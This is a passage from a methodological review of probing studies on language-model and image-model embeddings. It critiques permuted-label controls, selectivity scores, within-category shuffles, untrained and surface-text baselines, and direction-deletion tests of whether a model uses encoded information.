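Rand and Shuffle can't measure memorisation on held-out concepts, even though they resemble control tasks. Any score that random features get there must come from the scoring rule or from regularities that survived the randomisation, such as common features staying common. The 71.2% in the table and Shuffle's 0.10 on McRae therefore need different remedies. A smaller probe lowers the 71.2%, but a smaller k might even raise the 0.10, because it keeps the predictions closer to the average feature values.

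Subtracting the score of a control that breaks only the link between embeddings and features can still be useful, but it doesn't make sense for every metric.

### Permuted values and R²

In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff ran a large experiment with permuted labels, scoring each property separately by R². Their 58 properties include ratings of concreteness, pleasantness and smell, as well as word frequency and how fast people recognise a word. They tested five encoders, such as BERT Large, which read a whole text at once, and five decoders with 14 to 32 billion parameters, which predict text from left to right.

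For every property, model and layer, the researchers fitted a ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights. They averaged the results of ten runs, each using 4,000 words and five-fold cross-validation. They then shuffled the property's values among the words and repeated the procedure.

With permuted values, R² ranged from −0.58 to −0.01, whereas shuffled Binder ratings reached a per-concept ρ of 0.30. The results differ because predicting each property's mean can raise per-concept ρ but cannot raise R² above zero. The random-feature effect that Herasimchyk and colleagues found therefore depends on using a score that improves when a regression learns only the averages, and is not a general consequence of fitting regressions to embeddings.

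The values are negative because the regression fits chance correlations in the training words, which add noise to its predictions for new words. For ordinary least squares with n training words and d normally distributed embedding dimensions, the expected R² on permuted values is roughly −d/(n − d − 1). With 3,200 training words and the 1,024 dimensions of BERT Large, that is −0.47. The ridge penalty reduces the noise, so most values should be closer to zero.

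Tikhomirova and Wulff also compared ways of obtaining a word's vector. Presenting the word in a sentence gave better predictions of all 58 properties than presenting it alone, and averaging over 50 sentences worked best. Word frequency was easiest to predict from early layers, and concreteness and pleasantness from later ones.

### How a negative control inflates selectivity

Their main measure is selectivity, the real R² minus the permuted R². Because the permuted R² is negative, subtracting it raises the score. A regression with a real R² of 0.40 and a control of −0.20 has a selectivity of 0.60, although it explains only 40% of the variance in held-out words. A regression no better than predicting the mean would get 0.58 with the study's most negative control, −0.58.

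There is a case for the subtraction. The regression on real values also fits some noise, and the control estimates how much that costs. But it overestimates the cost. Suppose the best possible linear predictor explains a share s of a property's variance, and that fitting noise adds an error of c times the unexplained variance. For ordinary least squares, this gives approximately

real R² = s − (1 − s)c,

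permuted R² = −c,

selectivity = s − (1 − s)c + c = s(1 + c).

Permuted values are all noise for the regression, while only a share 1 − s of the real variance is noise. Selectivity is therefore s multiplied by 1 + c, which is 1.58 when the control is −0.58. Ridge regression complicates the formula because it also shrinks the useful part of the prediction, but the control still has the same flaw.

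If c were the same in every layer, the ranking of layers wouldn't change. If it varies, a layer can rank higher because its regression overfits more. Here are two invented layers with the most extreme controls from the study:

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance a linear predictor could explain (s) | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Permuted R² | −0.01 | −0.58 |
| Real R² | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Selectivity | 0.51 | 0.71 |

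Layer B contains less linear information and gives much worse predictions, but it wins easily on selectivity.

The encoders showed a similar but less extreme effect. The best layer was in the last fifth of the network in 29.66% of cases by raw R², but in only 7.41% by selectivity. A layer that is best by selectivity but not by raw R² must have a more negative control score than the layer that is best by raw R². Differences in control scores therefore changed which layer was best in at least 22% of the encoder cases, and the finding that late encoder layers are rarely best depends partly on subtracting those scores.

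Other conclusions are the same under selectivity and raw R². For decoders, the best layer was in the last fifth in less than 1% of cases by either measure. Sentence context improved the median by 0.112 in selectivity and 0.106 in raw R².

For R², it would be safer to report the raw value against a baseline of zero and use the permuted values to check the procedure. A permuted R² clearly above zero would reveal a problem, such as information leaking from the test words into training.

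### One classifier per feature

Oneata and colleagues also report selectivity, but they calculate the baseline instead of training a control. For each of the 278 features in their completed McRae norms, they take the F1 of a logistic regression and subtract the F1 of random guessing that answers "yes" as often as the feature occurs. If the feature applies to a share p of the concepts, this guessing has a precision and recall of p, so its F1 is also p.

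This correction is 11.4 points for every model, so it can't change their ranking. It is somewhat lenient, because always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 2p/(1 + p). Averaged over the features, this constant predictor would score at most about 20 points, or 9 after the correction. All the models score well above that, including one with no training at all:

| Model | Input | Corrected F1 |
|---|---|---|
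| SigLIP | Images, trained with captions | 50.1 |
| Gemma | Text | 49.8 |
| CLIP | Images, trained with captions | 48.4 |
| Swin-V2 | Images only | 47.0 |
| DeBERTa v3 | Text | 45.5 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 44.5 |
| FastText | Text, one vector per word | 40.2 |
| GloVe | Text, one vector per word | 39.1 |
| SigLIP, untrained | Images | 15.4 |

The text models predicted Binder's ratings slightly better than the image models did for the 155 words that also occur in the image collection. The root mean squared error was 0.67 points for Gemma, 0.71 for SigLIP and 0.89 for GloVe.

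These results rule out feature frequency as the main explanation, which a single F1@10 for the whole table can't do. The classifiers could still be relying on broad categories. Because GPT-4o produced the labels, they might favour text models, although image models did about as well on them.

The same model can get very different scores depending on how researchers extract its vectors. Oneata and colleagues got 18.8 with the isolated word and Gemma's input layer. Adding a space before the word, so that the software split it into tokens as it would inside a sentence, raised this to 32.8. They got 49.8 by using ten example sentences, taking the word's last token and averaging over the upper half of the layers.

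GPT-4o wrote the example sentences, which could have mentioned the properties the classifiers had to predict. To check this, Oneata and colleagues asked for sentences that avoided each word's known properties. With 50 sentences per word, the score fell only from 44.4 to 43.8.

A low score may therefore mean only that the researchers tested the wrong part of the model. Herasimchyk and colleagues took their vectors from BERT's input layer, so their results can't show how much the rest of the model encodes about a word.

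### Keeping the differences between groups

A property can be much more common in some groups than its overall base rate suggests. Suppose a dataset contains 100 animals, 60 of them dangerous, and 100 foods, 5 of them dangerous. A predictor that only distinguishes animals from food would rank a dangerous thing above a harmless one 81% of the time, counting ties as half. A plain shuffle spreads the 65 dangerous labels over all 200 concepts, and the same predictor drops to 50%. An embedding that scored 85% on the real labels would beat the plain shuffle by 35 points, although nearly all of that could come from recognising animals.

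A control for this problem would shuffle the labels among the animals and separately among the foods. Sixty random animals and five random foods would then be labeled dangerous. The category predictor would still score about 81%, and the embedding's lead would shrink to 4 points. That lead would be evidence that the embedding carries something more specific than the broad category.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) used such a control in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, a study of step-by-step reasoning in language models. They recorded a model's internal state at each token of its reasoning, copied each state into a run in which the model had to answer immediately, and labelled the state a success if that answer was correct. They trained linear probes to predict the label from the state. Early states lead to correct answers more often than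 late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting how far into the reasoning a state occurs.

Mehrafarin and Konstas tested this with two controls. One gives each position a fixed random label, which a probe can learn because the same positions recur in every question, like the words in Hewitt and Liang's sentences. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. The scores below, averaged over 25 tasks, are the probability that a probe ranks a successful state above an unsuccessful one:

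| Labels | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Fixed random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The middle row shows that the probes can partly identify a state's position, but success rates by position raise the score only about 0.03 to 0.05 above chance. Most of the real score must come from differences between states at the same position. A plain shuffle would have scored about 0.5 and couldn't have separated the two contributions.

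Another approach is to test a probe on a whole group of examples left out of its training. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, probed language models for factors that affect blame, such as whether a person acted intentionally. On their constructed stories, they trained each probe on seven types of scenario and tested it on an eighth, so that it couldn't benefit from settings and wording shared between training and test stories.

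For feature norms, one could train a classifier for "is dangerous" on weapons, drugs and vehicles, then test it on animals. It would have to rank tigers above zebras without training on any animal labels. If it succeeded, that would be strong evidence of a shared signal for danger. A failure would be harder to interpret, because an embedding might encode danger differently for animals than for weapons.

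### Untrained models and surface text

The controls so far change the labels. Others keep the labels and change the embeddings, for instance by replacing the trained model with an untrained one. An untrained model's layers transform its input at random but can preserve much of the information in it, such as colour and shape in an image. This is why the untrained SigLIP scores 15.4. The trained model scores 50.1, so about 35 points depend on training.

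Hewitt and Liang used a similar baseline for text, feeding ELMo's trained word vectors into an untrained network. A linear probe on the network's output tagged 96.3% of words correctly, almost as many as a probe on ELMo's trained second layer. But its selectivity was 20.6, compared with 31.4 for the second layer, which suggests that it relied more on identifying individual words.

An untrained BERT is a much less useful comparison at the input layer, because each token has a random vector. Unless two words share a token, their vectors are unrelated. The comparison is therefore close to the random-vector test by Chersoni and colleagues, which measures how much the regression gains from feature averages. It doesn't show how well a simpler description of the word, such as its spelling, would have predicted the property.

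A surface-text control tests whether simpler features of the text can predict the property as well as the embedding does. In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on language models' internal states to detect whether a set of documents contains one answer to a question, no answer or two conflicting answers. The best classifiers were right 91% of the time. With randomised labels, accuracy was 33.2%, about the level of guessing. A classifier given only weighted word counts reached 35.6%, and a ready-made model for judging whether one text supports another reached 36.9%.

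The word-count result shows that particular words don't give the answer away, but other surface cues still might. Huq and colleagues created each conflict by copying a document and changing the answer, so each of those sets contains two nearly identical texts. Overall word counts barely reflect this similarity, but a control that compared the documents with each other might detect it easily.

For feature norms, a surface control could predict properties from only a word's letters and length. An ending such as "-berry" is a good clue that a word names a fruit, and the embeddings probably encode some spelling. If the embeddings predicted properties better than this control, the improvement would have to come from something other than the spelling patterns the control can detect.

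| Control | What a clearly higher real score rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Plain shuffle of a feature | The feature's overall frequency explains the score | Categories, spelling |
| Shuffle within categories | Frequency and broad categories explain the score | Smaller groups, related properties |
| Random vector for each word | Feature averages explain the score | Categories, spelling |
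| Untrained network | The unprocessed input explains the score | Training added only category information |
| Surface text | The surface cues available to the control explain the score | Other surface cues, categories |

### Testing the mapping on word senses

A trained mapping can also be tested on a task it wasn't trained for. Chronis and colleagues trained a mapping on one feature list per word, then applied it to individual occurrences of words in sentences. If the predictions match each word's meaning in context, the mapping has learned more than which words belong together in the norms.

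For their first test, they took over a million pairs of occurrences of the same noun from a corpus in which annotators had marked the sense of each word. A pair might be *right* as an entitlement and *right* as a direction. They predicted features for both occurrences, computed the cosine between the two predictions, and compared that cosine with the similarity of the two senses in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges senses in a hierarchy.

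After mapping, the best correlation with sense similarity was 0.41 using the McRae features and 0.42 using Buchanan's. But cosines between the original BERT vectors also correlated with sense similarity at 0.41, so the mapping preserved the information about senses that BERT already had. These correlations don't show that the named features are correct, because arbitrary mixtures of those features could give the same cosines.

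The second test does depend on the names. The McRae norms list 20 ambiguous words, such as *hose*, with separate entries for each sense. Chronis and colleagues left these words out of training, collected 1,093 occurrences of them from a corpus, and compared the predicted features with the entry for the right sense. Partial least squares and the neural network both reached a mean average precision of 0.50 on the McRae norms. That is a good result for words outside the training data, especially since the norms omit many true features.

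The score doesn't measure only sensitivity to context, though. Label propagation, which spreads features between neighbouring words, had a correlation of 0.10 or less with sense similarity in the first test. Yet it scored 0.30 on the McRae homonyms and, in its best version, 0.58 on Buchanan's. (The accompanying text gives 0.42 as the best Buchanan result, so one figure may be an error.) Some of the precision may therefore come from features that are common in general or fit both senses.

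Also scoring each prediction against the wrong sense would distinguish these explanations. For *hose* in a sentence about watering flowers, the prediction should match the garden entry much better than the leggings entry. A mapping that returns the same features for every sentence would match each entry equally well whether the sentence was about watering flowers or about leggings.

The grammatical applications include similar comparisons. In one, Chronis and colleagues compared phrases such as "a beautiful three days" with "three beautiful days". The predicted values for the features "measure" and "unit" were higher for *days* in the first phrase. Linguists would expect this because that construction treats the days as a single quantity. Word frequency, spelling and the noun's usual category can't explain the difference, since the noun is the same in both phrases. The embedding must have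 supplied information about the context, although other differences between the phrases, such as word order, could also contribute.

### Information that a model contains but may not use

Even a perfect prediction wouldn't show that the language model uses the property. A regression finds whatever combination of embedding dimensions predicts "has feathers", but the later layers of the model may never combine them that way. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that the presence of information in a network must be interpreted carefully. Tikhomirova and Wulff express the same reservation about their own results.

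To test whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change its internal state and see how its output changes. Yu and colleagues moved the state along the direction their probe had found for a factor such as intention, and checked whether the model's judgements of blame changed as psychological theory predicts. They also moved the state equally far in a random direction, and along a direction from a probe trained on shuffled labels. Without these comparisons, a change in the output might only show that they had disturbed the model.

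The choice of which output to measure matters too. Huq and colleagues swapped internal states between examples, and the classifier's predictions at later layers changed accordingly. This shows that the information persists through later layers, but not that the model acts on it. The swap also had some influence on the generated text, but didn't fully determine the answer.

### What removing a direction can show

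The most common test of use is to delete the probe's direction. If h is the model's internal vector and w the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, researchers replace h with

h′ = h − (h·w)w

and let the model continue. If it then does worse, they conclude that it needed the information, and if nothing changes, that it didn't.

Both conclusions assume that the deletion removed the information, but Jiang (2026) found in *Refit the Probe* that it usually doesn't. Jiang trained small models on formal tasks, such as tracking whether a string has contained an odd number of ones so far (parity) or how deeply its brackets are nested. After deleting the direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered vectors. The new probe was as accurate as the old one, at 1.000, for one model on the bracket task, and accuracy went from 0.987 to 0.988 for another model on parity.

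For example, suppose a vector stores the same value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Setting that coordinate to zero leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y from the second copy. If the model was using the first copy, its performance collapses even though y is still in the vector. Its performance doesn't change if it was using the second copy, even though it depends on y.

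Copies like these are likely in word embeddings, where many correlated dimensions carry similar information. The direction a probe learns can also be misleading, because a classifier may give weight to some dimensions only to cancel noise in others. Mehrafarin and Konstas compared their probes' weights with the direction along which successful and unsuccessful states differ, and for LLaMA the median cosine was only about 0.3.

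A stricter method deletes one direction, trains a new probe, deletes that probe's direction too, and repeats until no linear probe can do better than guessing. Because deleting many directions damages a model anyway, Jiang compared this with deleting the same number of random directions. On parity and a permutation-tracking task, deleting a single direction had made essential information look unimportant, lowering performance by at most 4.9%. Deleting the full set lowered performance by between 78% and 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and model, whereas deleting random directions lowered it by at most 4%.

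In one training run, the strict method gave the opposite result. After Jiang removed 23 directions, a new probe for parity was right 51.4% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, yet the model still solved the task. So the model could solve the task without the answer being linearly readable at that layer, even though a linear probe could read it there before the removal.

The layer where a probe is most accurate may also be the wrong place to look for evidence that the model uses the property. In a version of the language model Pythia retrained on the bracket task, probe accuracy peaked in layer 11, but deleting the probe's direction did the most damage in layer 7. This was the single-direction test, so it shows only which layer is most fragile, but it is still a reason not to assume that the layer with the highest probe accuracy is the most important one.

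The strict method removes only what a linear probe can detect, so a non-linear trace may remain. It also becomes harder with larger vectors. In the 768-dimensional pretrained models that Jiang tested, removing up to 256 directions reduced the probe's performance to chance in only 4 of 16 cases.

The heavy overlap between word properties would add another difficulty. Removing every linear trace of "has feathers" would probably also remove most of what distinguishes birds from other animals. If the model then made mistakes about feathers, the cause might be the loss of the category rather than the specific property, and comparing with the removal of random directions wouldn't reveal this. A better comparison would remove a related property, such as "has a beak", and test whether the model makes fewer mistakes about feathers than it does when "has feathers" is removed.
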